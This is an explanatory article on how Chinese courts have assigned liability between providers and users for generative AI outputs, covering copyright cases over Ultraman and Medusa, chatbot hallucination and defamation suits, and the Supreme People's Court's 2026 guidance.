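# Chinese court rulings on generative AI: platform liability and personality rights

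## The courts, the statutes and the services in dispute

Since 2024, Chinese courts have been deciding who is liable when a generative AI service copies a protected character, clones a voice, swaps faces or falsely attributes a crime to someone. The choice is usually between the provider, meaning the company that offers the service to the public, and the user who typed the prompt or uploaded the pictures, and courts have not always chosen the same one. A court in Guangzhou ordered an image service to pay damages over pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, while a court in Shanghai held the user liable and cleared the platform in a case about another copied character. The damages are mostly small, but the rulings matter because China has no general AI law. The country had more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and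 other disputes* (2026). Until the Supreme People's Court issued the first nationwide guidance that September, those companies had to work out their liability mostly from general statutes and a handful of judgments.

### The internet courts and the weight of a judgment

Many of the leading cases come from China's three internet courts, which opened in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They handle disputes that arise online, and China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025) credits them with working out how to conduct litigation online. They belong to the lowest tier of the court system and hear only first-instance cases from their own city. A party who loses can appeal to an intermediate court in that city or, for some subjects, to a specialised court.

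The 2018 rules gave the internet courts jurisdiction over online copyright disputes and most other online wrongs, which is why they heard the early generative AI cases. Since 1 November 2025, under new rules translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025), online copyright claims and claims over reputation and general personality rights have gone to ordinary local courts. The internet courts gained disputes about data, personal information, privacy, virtual property and unfair competition. The Supreme People's Court said it wanted them to concentrate on new and difficult cases. China IP Law Update raised the possibility that the court now regards the copyright questions as settled, which would be surprising given how much the 2026 guidance leaves open. Someone who pleads a face swap as misuse of personal information can still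 go to an internet court, but someone defamed by a chatbot would normally start in an ordinary district court.

None of these judgments binds another court. China has no binding precedent in the common-law sense, so a ruling from Hangzhou settles the dispute between its parties and a judge in Chengdu with the same facts may decide otherwise. What a ruling can acquire is persuasive force, and that depends largely on whether the Supreme People's Court picks it up. The legal scholar Susan Finder ranks the possibilities in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*:

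- **Guiding cases** have the approval of the Supreme People's Court's judicial committee, its highest deliberative body. Judges with a similar case are supposed to refer to them, and they are binding in fact if not in form.
- **Reference cases** are edited judgments in a national database that opened in early 2024. It held 5,216 of them by late December 2025.
- **Typical cases** are edited summaries that the court publishes as models, a practice that goes back to at least 1985. They have no official definition or internal ranking, but lower courts and lawyers read them as signals of policy.

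Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, prefers typical cases for new problems because the court can publish them faster than it can draft rules. Lower courts also publish collections. The Beijing Internet Court issued its own typical AI cases in September 2025, which show how that court reasons but lack the Supreme People's Court's endorsement.

### Fault, notice and the red flag

The Civil Code, in force since 2021, has three bases for liability, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Fault liability is the default under Article 1165, and the claimant must generally prove that the defendant was at fault. Where a statute presumes fault, the defendant must disprove it. No-fault liability applies only where a statute specifically provides for it, as with a manufacturer's defective products.

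If the law treated a chatbot's false answer like a defective product, the provider would be liable for every harmful mistake, however careful it had been. Under Article 1165, a claimant must instead show that the provider breached its duty of care by failing to take the precautions the law expects. Most of the argument in these cases is about what those precautions are.

Two more articles deal with online services whose users do the harm. Article 1195 contains the notice rule, often called the safe harbour. If someone posts a doctored photograph on a forum, the person pictured can send the forum a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The forum must then pass the notice to the poster and promptly take necessary measures, such as deleting the picture or disabling the link. If it does nothing, it becomes jointly liable with the poster for the additional harm. The poster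 can respond by declaring that the picture is lawful, and the forum then restores it unless the complainant takes the matter to the authorities or to court.

Under Article 1197, a network service is jointly liable with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's infringement and did not take necessary measures, even if nobody complained. Lawyers call this the red-flag rule. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), published in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, explains that the infringement is as conspicuous as a red flag, so the service cannot pretend not to have seen it.

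Both articles assume that a user does wrong through an intermediary service. This only partly fits generative services. A user may prompt an image model for a protected character, but when a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for someone in answer to an innocent question, no user has done anything wrong. The judges who drafted the 2026 guidance thought generative services were similar enough to intermediary services to apply the notice rule by analogy.

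Copyright law distinguishes direct from contributory infringement. Direct infringement means doing something reserved to the right holder, such as copying a work, without permission. Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe when one knew or should have known of the infringement. Whether a provider copies or only helps its users copy depends a good deal on how its service works.

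### Generators, hosts and LoRA models

An image generator creates a new picture in response to a user's prompt. Its model has learned from a very large number of captioned images how words relate to shapes and colours, and it stores this as numerical weights, not as a searchable library of pictures. Most such models start with random noise and remove it in small steps, using the prompt to guide each step.

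The user has some control over the output. The first case in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of typical AI cases, concerns a user who made a portrait with the image model Stable Diffusion. The user chose a model, typed prompts for what to include and negative prompts for what to exclude, and set the parameters. When the judges examined the process in court, changing individual prompts or parameters produced different pictures. However, the user did not choose the training data, and on a commercial service the provider also decides which requests to block.

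On an upload platform, a picture exists before the platform receives it, and afterwards it sits at an address where the right holder can find it and the platform can delete it. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, treats this as the central difference between upload platforms and generators. A generator's infringing output is not stored in advance, so the right holder often has no link to put in a notice, and deletion achieves little. The useful remedy is to stop the model from generating the infringing content again.

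Prevention is hard for the same reason. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, pointed out that an output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt together. According to his remarks in Cheng (2026), *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a provider cannot foresee every prompt or check every output in advance. It can act once somebody tells it about a problem.

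Some of the disputed services act as both generator and host, because they let users train LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models. Retraining a whole image model to draw one character well would be expensive, so LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer of the model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, full retraining adjusts a million values. LoRA instead trains two smaller tables, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000, with 16,000 values in total, and adds their product to the original. A few pictures of a character can be enough to train such an add-on, and anyone who loads it with the base model can then generate that character in new poses and scenes.

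On a LoRA platform, one user may upload the pictures and train the add-on, another may use it to generate images, and the platform may supply the base model and computing power and publish the result for others. The add-on and its sample images are stored files, which the platform can find and remove much as a forum removes a photograph, but the new images are produced by a generator. This makes it difficult to say in general whether such a platform is a host, and courts have looked closely at what each platform did.

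The developer, who builds and trains the model, is not always the provider. They were the same company in the Hangzhou case about a chatbot's false answer, where the defendant had built the language model and ran the app. But a provider can also rent a model from someone else, and it may then be able to filter prompts and outputs but not retrain the model. The Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider such differences in control when dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users.

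### Administrative rules as evidence of care

Regulators wrote rules for these services before the courts had many cases about them. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 (*人工智能的法律探究*, a 2024 survey by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons). Fang (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, identifies respect for intellectual property and the protection of personal information as the Measures' main requirements for providers. Providers must also run a complaints channel and, when they discover unlawful content, stop generating it and correct the model.

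These are administrative rules. A provider that breaks them answers to a regulator, and the breach does not by itself entitle a copyright owner or a defamed person to damages. But a judge assessing fault in a civil case can use the rules to help decide what a careful provider would have done. Liang, writing about the Hangzhou chatbot case, describes the courts' fault test as aligned with the Interim Measures. The Shanghai ruling on a copied character also suggests this link. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the platform escaped liability because it had a complaint mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreement, and nothing showed that it was at fault. Such measures would probably not always be enough, since a provider can have a complaints page and ignore the complaints it receives.

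Labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must attach a visible or audible notice to synthetic content that might mislead people, and must write a hidden label into the file's metadata. Distribution platforms must check for these hidden labels and warn viewers, and users who post synthetic material must declare it. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling as a driver of the tougher enforcement of 2026. In a civil case, a missing label may suggest carelessness, but labelling a cloned voice does not replace the permission of the person it belongs to, even if listeners know it is a clone.

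### The 2026 Opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its Opinions on Lawfully Trying Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence. The document has 24 articles in five parts, which cover general principles, civil wrongs, intellectual property, procedure and crime, and the courts' own working methods. It is judicial policy, not a statute or a formal judicial interpretation, which the court uses to issue binding readings of a law. It creates no new law but tells judges how to apply the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and other existing statutes to AI. Zhao expects this guidance to carry significant practical authority because the court system is hierarchical.

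In Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026), Finder explains the court's choice of form. The court intends judicial interpretations to last, and they are slow to draft, so they are poorly suited to a fast-moving technology. A drafting group began work in 2025 under the court's research office, with a large contribution from the division that handles intellectual property. It reviewed the questions that lower-court judges had sent to an internal advice platform, the AI cases in the national database, and foreign law. It then consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments, but not the general public.

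The court was fairly open about the project during drafting. Li Jian, who heads the intellectual property division, described a cautious, case-by-case approach in March 2026, as reported in MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026), and officials announced the drafting again in April. The most debated question was whether rules would hold back the industry, according to Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University in CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The judicial committee went through the text line by line and had the drafters add provisions on dead people's likenesses and on crime. The drafters could not agree on whether AI output can have copyright or whether training on protected works is fair use, so they left both out. They told the committee that for now they would guide lower courts on these points through reference cases and published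 answers.

Individual judgments therefore remain the main source on several questions, and the table lists the main judgments. People's Court Daily also mentions a case in which the court held a provider liable after its AI made up a criminal charge.

| Date | Court | Right at issue | Result | Sum awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Beijing Internet Court | Copyright in an AI-generated portrait | User who made the picture owns the copyright; blogger who reused it liable | 500 yuan |
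| February 2024 | Guangzhou Internet Court | Copyright in Ultraman | Provider liable for direct infringement | 10,000 yuan |
| April 2024 | Beijing Internet Court | Voice | Unauthorised AI copy of an identifiable voice infringes | 250,000 yuan |
| June 2024 | Beijing Internet Court | Portrait and personal information in face-swap videos | App operator liable over personal information, not portrait | Damages and an apology |
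| September 2024, upheld December 2024 | Hangzhou Internet Court; Hangzhou Intermediate Court | Copyright in Ultraman | LoRA platform liable for contributory infringement | 30,000 yuan |
| 3 November 2025 | Shanghai Jinshan District Court | Copyright in the character Medusa | User liable for direct infringement; platform not liable | Judgment unpublished when Chambers wrote |
| Reported January 2026 | Hangzhou Internet Court | Loss from a chatbot's false answer | Claim dismissed | None (9,999 yuan claimed) |

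## Copyright in generated images and who infringes it

Chinese copyright law gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, and three of them come up in the image cases. Reproduction means making a copy. Adaptation means altering a work to create a new one (Bird & Bird, *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*, 2024). Dissemination over information networks means putting a work online so that people can reach it at a time and place they choose.

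To prove direct infringement of any of these rights, the owner must show that the company's picture is substantially similar to the protected one and that the company had access to the original. Contributory infringement takes more proof, because someone else must have infringed directly and the company must have been at fault. Good precautions can therefore clear a provider of contributory infringement, but a provider that infringes directly must still stop, although its precautions may reduce what it pays.

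### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024 against a company whose website offered a chatbot and an image generator. A note published with the English translation of the ruling (Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024) describes it as possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement. The claimant held the exclusive Chinese licence for Ultraman from the character's Japanese owner, Tsuburaya Productions. In December 2023 the claimant found that prompts naming Ultraman returned recognisable pictures of him, and it sued for 300,000 yuan.

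Ultraman is famous in China and streams on large platforms there, so the judges presumed that the company had access to the original pictures. The prompt "Ultraman" returned a picture identical to a protected one, according to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, and the judges found that this infringed the reproduction right. Other pictures kept part of the original design and added new features, which infringed the adaptation right. The presumption of access is a little odd because the company had not built the model, and Ultraman's face got into the output through the model's training, regardless of what the company's staff had seen.

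KWM and Bird & Bird both report that the judges did not rule separately on dissemination because the claim concerned the same acts. Foerg (2024), in *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, reads the judgment as also finding the dissemination right infringed.

The company mainly argued that it rented the model from another firm and only connected it to the website. The judges rejected this because, under the Interim Measures, a company is a provider even if it uses the model through someone else's programming interface. Damages also required fault, and the judges found that the company had failed to take three precautions. The website had no way for copyright owners to complain. It did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, although users might not understand the risk. It also did not label its pictures as AI-generated, and the judges thought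 labels would protect copyright owners as well as the public.

After receiving the court papers, the company blocked "Ultraman" and phrases containing the word. But Foerg reports that "Tiga", the name of an Ultraman character, still produced infringing pictures at trial. The court ordered the company to extend its measures until no Ultraman-related prompt produced a substantially similar picture. This order is hard to meet for a company that cannot retrain the model, since users can describe the character without naming him.

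The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the company had not trained any model. The firm that had built the model was not a defendant, so the judges did not consider its liability. They awarded 10,000 yuan, including the claimant's expenses. The character's fame favoured a higher sum, but the company had acted on the complaint and only its paying members could generate the pictures. The judges also warned against overburdening providers while the industry was young.

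### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

The same licensee filed its next case on 20 February 2024, twelve days after winning in Guangzhou. The defendant, which the law firm CMS names as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform where some users had trained LoRA models of Ultraman and others used those models to generate pictures. The licensee again sought 300,000 yuan, but this time its copyright claim concerned dissemination.

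On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for contributory infringement. It found no direct infringement because users had uploaded the pictures and decided what to publish, and nothing showed that the platform had joined with them in supplying infringing works. The platform also had no general duty to check training pictures in advance. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* translates at some length the court's reasons for finding contributory infringement.

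The platform's homepage was probably the most damaging evidence. It showed Ultraman pictures and models under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", with the character visible on the covers, which made it hard for the platform to claim that it had not noticed them. The judges also thought that the LoRA models made infringement easier to foresee. An ordinary generator's output is fairly random, but an Ultraman add-on draws Ultraman every time, and any number of users can load it. The court thought the platform should have taken more care because it earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models, but its user agreement said that it would not review uploads. After the licensee sued, the platform blocked the content and started checking for intellectual property problems, which the judges took as proof that it could have done so earlier.

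These findings also defeated the safe-harbour defence. The platform had argued that it supplied a neutral tool, that its user agreement contained copyright clauses, and that it had a procedure for removing content on notice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the evidence did not clearly show that there was a complaint channel in a reasonably visible place. A better channel might not have protected the platform, because the red-flag rule does not require a notice.

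The court awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons. It refused to order the deletion of everything connected with Ultraman, since users might keep pictures on the platform for private study or enjoyment. In explaining this refusal, the judges also commented on training, and their comments have attracted more attention than the award. They reasoned that a model generally uses earlier works to learn patterns and styles, keeps them only temporarily and does not show them to the public. They said training "may be deemed fair use" (translated by Lou, 2025, in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*) if there is no evidence that it aims to use the work's original expression, interferes with the work's normal use or unreasonably harms its owner.

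CMS calls this the first Chinese judgment to find that training complies with fair use. That seems too strong, because the remark was conditional and made in deciding what to delete. CMS's reading also fits poorly with Article 24 of the Copyright Law, which lists the situations in which people may use a work without permission. Training is not one of them, as Cai and Qiu (2026) point out in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*.

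The appeal did not settle the matter, because the licensee appealed only on unfair competition and the Hangzhou Intermediate Court declined to discuss fair use. The court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024. (Song and Wang give 20 December, but Hogan Lovells, CMS and Lou all give the 30th.) The judges reasoned that unfair competition law only supplements copyright law, and that a claimant should not use it to have the same acts judged twice. They also saw no sign that the platform had sought an improper advantage. On this point they counted in its favour the measures it took after the lawsuit, which the lower court had held against it.

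### The Medusa case

The Shanghai case began much like the Hangzhou one, but the claimant sued the user as well as the platform. The user, Li, took more than twenty screenshots of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*, and used them to train two LoRA models on an image platform. Li then published and sold the models, and other people used them to generate images of Medusa.

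On 3 November 2025 the Shanghai Jinshan District Court held Li liable for infringing the reproduction and dissemination rights. It found no infringement of the adaptation right, because Li had contributed too little creative input to the pictures for them to count as new works, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. The court cleared the platform, which had given users notices about infringement, set up complaint and review procedures, promptly removed the infringing models, updated its screening and forwarded the claimant's notices.

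Li appealed, and the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court ruled on 29 April 2026. Cai and Qiu report that the appeal judges agreed that Li had infringed both rights but changed the reasoning on reproduction. The district court had found copying at every stage, from collecting the screenshots to training and using the models. The appeal judges held that feeding pictures into a LoRA model infringes the reproduction right only once the model generates something substantially similar to them. They reasoned that a LoRA model retains a statistical compression of what it has learned and may not be able to recreate the originals.

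This helps anyone who trains a model that never reproduces its sources. It also puts Li in an odd position, because if the copying happens only when a picture appears, much of it happened when strangers typed prompts into the platform, possibly long after Li had finished training. Holding Li responsible for those pictures seems reasonable, since Li supplied the character's appearance and sold the means of drawing it. But it means that the direct infringer need not be the person who entered the prompt.

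The appeal judges also agreed that the platform was not at fault. They thought deciding whether Li's pictures were substantially similar to Medusa took some expertise, so the infringement was not obvious to a service paying ordinary attention. The platform reviewed models before publication, had a reporting button on each model's page and took the models down after notice. The case differs from the Hangzhou one mostly in its facts. Medusa was apparently harder to recognise than Ultraman, and the Hangzhou platform had advertised the infringing models and promised not to check them.

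An AI search service that links to other people's files is less directly involved in the copying. In 2026, a court ruled that one such service was not liable for linking to pirated television.

### Whether the provider makes the copy

The argument for direct liability runs as follows:

1. The generated picture is substantially similar to a protected work.
2. The provider's system made the picture.
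3. The provider had no licence.
4. So the provider copied the work without permission.

In both Ultraman cases, the similarity and the lack of a licence were fairly easy to show. The dispute is about whether a company copies something whenever its system does. The obvious objection is that the user chose the content. The provider runs the same software for everyone, and a picture of Ultraman appears only because somebody asked for one. On this view, the provider is like the owner of a self-service photocopier, who may be liable for helping customers copy but does not make the copies.

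The photocopier comparison is imperfect because a photocopier customer brings the original, while someone who types "Ultraman" supplies only a name. Providers can cite Zhou Jiahai's point that they cannot foresee every prompt, but it is more relevant to whether they were at fault than to who made the copy.

If a user types "Ultraman standing on a bridge at night" into a model with no add-on, the user supplies a name and a setting. Everything that makes the picture infringing, such as the suit and the face, comes from a model that the provider chose to offer. The provider's direct liability therefore looks plausible. Treating the user as the only direct infringer would mean that the user copied a drawing without supplying one.

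Suppose the user first uploads thirty pictures of Ultraman, trains an add-on and types the same prompt. The provider's computers do almost exactly what they did before, so if running the system is enough for direct liability, the provider is liable again. That is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai ruling. The user's choice explains that ruling much better, because the user has now supplied the character's appearance as well as his name.

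Neither view works well for both examples. A more promising test is who supplied the protected expression, meaning the particular design rather than the idea of a giant superhero. Under this test, the direct infringer would be the provider in the bare-model example and the user who trained the add-on in the other. The test would still be hard to apply in some cases. For example, if a base model could already draw Ultraman fairly well before anyone trained an add-on, it would take technical evidence to work out where a given picture came from.

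Hogan Lovells argues that if users are involved enough in making a picture to own its copyright, it is unreasonable to place most of the liability for it on the platform. But users can also be liable for pictures in which they own no copyright. Li contributed too little to create a new work but was still a direct infringer, because copying requires no creativity.

### How far the three courts agree

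Some practitioners think the courts have already settled when a platform is liable. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, write that courts in the three regions have reached a consensus. By their account, a platform does not infringe directly when users upload the data, enter the prompts and publish the results. It has no duty to screen inputs in advance and is liable only if it fails to take reasonable care. Chambers also describes the principles as consistent, with direct liability reserved for platforms that supply infringing training data, control the generation process or collude with users.

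This description fits the Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings well but the Guangzhou ruling poorly. The Guangzhou court found direct infringement because, as Chambers explains, the system generated the pictures on its own in response to prompts. The company arguably controlled the generation process, although it had less access to its model's workings than most providers have. If renting a model and connecting it to a website counts as control, the exception covers nearly every commercial image generator.

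The rulings also differ on points outside the supposed consensus. The Guangzhou judges found that pictures made from short prompts infringed the adaptation right, while the Jinshan judges thought Li's generated pictures could not infringe that right because they were not new works. The Guangzhou order requires the company to block prompts in advance for at least one character, so it is hard to say that the company is free from screening. The Hangzhou copyright claim concerned dissemination, so the judges there did not have to decide who had reproduced Ultraman when the platform generated his image.

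The courts seem to agree about damages. All three looked at complaint channels, warnings to users and what the company did once it knew of the problem. On who makes the copy, one court ruled against a provider that offered a ready-made generator, and two ruled in favour of platforms whose users had trained the models. None of the rulings concerns a developer that trained a large model on works it had selected, and Cai and Qiu doubt that the standard for such a developer can be inferred from the existing cases.

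### Copyright under the 2026 Opinions

Under Article 12 of the 2026 Opinions, which covers infringing output, nobody escapes liability merely because an AI system generated the content. Each party's liability should match its control over the output and its duty of care. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Li Jian of the Supreme People's Court said that to decide whether each party was at fault and how seriously, judges should consider the technology and the business model, each party's part in generating the content, who fed in the training data, the precautions taken and the profits made.

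The question about training data fits the difference between a ready-made generator and a user-trained add-on quite well. But the factors are all used to decide fault, and Li Jian's account does not cover when a provider counts as a direct infringer. That classification may matter less for damages than it used to, because a judge can weigh control and precautions either way. It could still matter when a copyright owner wants to stop a provider that has been careful.

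The article also divides the burden of proof. A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must first show that the system generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works, with scientific support if necessary. In An (2026), *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则*, Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences regards this as the most significant change because it forces developers to disclose how their systems work. Under a separate rule, a user who knew or should have known of an earlier work and uses AI to generate something substantially similar infringes copyright, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

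A court may find developers not liable for someone else's infringing use of their code if they offer some of the code modules for AI software free and open source, and publicly explain what the modules do and their security risks. This could protect some of the developers whose work is used by platforms like the Hangzhou one. It is less clear whether a complete set of model weights would count as a code module.

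Under the disclosure duty, a developer may have to produce records of training on protected works without permission, yet the Opinions do not say whether such training is lawful. An's article describes the disagreement on this question among those consulted on the draft. Supporters of fair use compared training to human learning, argued that it usually does not reproduce the works, and said that finding and paying millions of scattered owners would be prohibitively expensive. Opponents replied that models sometimes do reproduce their training data or generate competing works, that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment, and that the current statute does not allow for such an exception. The Shanghai appeal ruling offers developers another argument, at least for LoRA models. If training is not reproduction until the model recreates a work, they may not need an exception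 to the reproduction right.

The drafters also did not address whether a generated picture can itself have copyright. To qualify, a work needs a human author, originality and some form of expression. The Beijing Internet Court was lenient toward the user in its 2023 ruling on the Stable Diffusion portrait, but courts have since asked for more evidence of human control. In September 2025, according to Chambers, the Beijing court rejected a claim because the claimant could not provide complete records of how the picture was made. Two months later the Shanghai Huangpu District Court held that a loose list of prompts expresses only ideas, which copyright does not protect.

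## What care an AI provider owes

In the copyright cases, a user had often done something wrong as well. But when a chatbot gives a false answer to an innocent question, the provider is often the only possible defendant, and the case then depends mostly on the provider's duty of care.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that a restaurant owner has a conviction for fraud. Under strict product liability, the provider would have to pay damages even if it had been careful. Under fault liability, the owner has to show what more the provider should have done, such as checking a source before saying that someone committed a crime. The notice rule applies only if the provider keeps generating the false answer after the owner complains. The provider's duties to regulators are separate and don't entitle the owner to damages.

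Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, points out in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) that a court can order someone to stop damaging another person's reputation without finding fault or loss. If the injured person asks for damages, Cheng explains, fault must be proved.

### The invented campus

In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university did not have. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After he gave it admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

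The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) explains why the offer did not bind the company. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a promise or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate an offer, and it had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. The judges also thought the user could not reasonably rely on a promise a chatbot had generated at random.

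Most of these reasons depend on the facts of the case. If an airline set up a chatbot to handle refunds, it would be using the chatbot to communicate with customers about money, and customers would have more reason to believe an offer.

The court also rejected the user's argument for strict liability. The judges followed the Interim Measures in classifying the chatbot as a service, and held that it was not a product under the Product Quality Law. They reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. They also found that wrong information is not usually highly dangerous in itself, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer. They worried that liability without fault would hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, who heads one of the court's divisions, wrote in a commentary that a fault standard can develop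 along with the technology.

The lack of an inspection standard seems to be the strongest reason, but it applies mainly to general-purpose chatbots. An AI tool that only calculates drug doses has a specific use, and someone could test its answers. The 2026 Opinions deal with AI products separately from generative AI services, so the Hangzhou ruling probably does not settle what happens when a language model runs inside a robot or a medical device.

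The judges then set out the company's duty of care, which is strictest for content that the law prohibits. A provider must review such content rigorously, but for ordinary mistakes it does not have to guarantee accuracy. According to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (Song and Wang, 2026), the judges noted that the Interim Measures only require effective steps to improve accuracy. They also thought it technically unrealistic to check every answer when users can ask about anything.

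The provider must still warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and must add a specific warning when answering professional questions that affect someone's safety or property. It must also use standard industry technical measures to make its service about as reliable as the market average. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the required security filings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. The judges found these measures were enough. One weakness of judging providers by the industry average is that none of them is at fault if they are all careless in the same way.

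The user would probably have lost even under a stricter standard. He said the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply and spend money on checking the facts and suing. But he offered no evidence of these losses, and the judges found that the answer had not materially affected his decision. Song and Wang point out that the ruling does not settle what a provider owes when a false answer leads to psychological harm or death, especially among children and other vulnerable users.

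### The lawyer and the prison sentence

In September 2024 the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang found that Baidu's search engine linked his name with phrases such as "sentenced" and "expelled from the Party". Its AI answer contained the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, along with a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through its advertising enquiry line and a Beijing government hotline. Baidu never completely removed the claim.

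Li sued for deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan in lost earnings and compensation for distress. Baidu replied that hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes generate, were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology. It also argued that it was a technical service provider and that the principle of technological neutrality protected it.

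In 2026, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ended the case by finding that Baidu had infringed Li's right to reputation. The judges reasoned that Baidu's AI had published an answer combining his photograph with false information. They found that the answer clearly referred to Li and was bound to lower people's opinion of him, and that Baidu was at fault. On this reasoning, Baidu produced and published the answer itself, unlike a forum, which only passes on what other people write.

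Li won a written apology but no damages. The judges took into account that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had taken remedial measures. The technology's early stage is a strange reason for refusing damages. It bears on which precautions a careful company would take, but once a court has found that the company took too few, it does not make the victim's loss any smaller. Chen Kun of Nanjing University defends the outcome in Legal Daily, arguing that it leaves AI companies room to make mistakes and improve. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as stopping short of strict liability.

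The Hangzhou and Nanjing rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. The Hangzhou user claimed a purely economic loss, and the judges would treat causing such a loss as wrongful only if the company had breached a duty. Li's claim concerned his reputation, which is a personality right and has stronger protection.

Warnings also mattered less in Li's case. The Hangzhou user had seen notices that answers might be wrong, and he was able to check the university's website. A notice might make some of Baidu's readers doubt its answer about Li, but a potential client who sees a prison sentence next to a lawyer's photograph may still choose another lawyer. Li had also complained to the company several times, whereas the Hangzhou user had corrected only the chatbot.

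It is less clear how the Hangzhou court's grading applies to a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. Such a claim is an inaccuracy, for which warnings and customary measures might be enough, but it is also defamatory, and defamation is unlawful content. Commenting on the Hangzhou ruling in People's Court Daily, Cheng Xiao wrote that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates content that the law expressly prohibits. In his article on reputation, however, he treats the statutory duties to prevent false or unlawful output as duties to take proper steps, which a provider can fulfil even if a false statement gets through. The second view fits fault liability better, since the first would come close to strict liability for every defamatory answer.

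Xu Minchuan of Southeast University takes a middle position in Legal Daily, arguing that a provider may not be able to foresee a particular false statement but can take precautions, because it knows that models hallucinate and that false claims about crimes do serious damage. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and other scholars suggest requiring AI systems to consult an authoritative database or several sources before answering questions about crime.

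The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026) describes the court's ruling that a user who published an AI-written video script about a dead livestreamer should first have verified its claims about the livestreamer's agency. The user had to apologise and pay some damages, even though the AI had drawn on online articles.

### Producer, intermediary or something new

Scholars disagree about the legal status of AI providers, which affects whether a victim has to complain before anyone is liable. Cheng Xiao argues that the output is the provider's own act, because developers shape it by choosing and labelling the training data and designing the model, and because regulations require providers to prevent harmful output. He concludes that providers cannot use the notice rule as a defence and are liable for their own fault. Cheng reports that Zhou Xuefeng takes a similar view, regarding the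 output of large language models as information that the provider itself creates and publishes, and that Yao Zhiwei argues that an AI search service does more than link to its sources because it edits them into an answer.

A case in Yangcheng Evening News's *依法惩治“按键伤企”！* (2026) gives this view some support. A complaints website rewrote a user's complaint about a clothing company and added false details. The Guangzhou Internet Court treated the website as a content provider and held it directly liable. If rewriting a complaint makes a website a content provider, composing a whole answer should make an AI provider one too. But the website was also trying to make money from deleting posts, so its conduct was much more deliberate than a hallucination.

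The main objection to treating AI providers as content providers is that they control their output less than publishers do. Xu Wei of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law raised this objection in 2023, also citing China's few statutory rules on content providers' liability. Cheng, who reports Xu's argument, agrees that AI providers' control is incomplete but would consider this when deciding fault. Under his approach, a provider that has broken a statutory duty is negligent. Otherwise, a court should ask whether the provider could have prevented the false statement with the technology available at the time. He cites the civil-law scholar Wang Liming for this approach.

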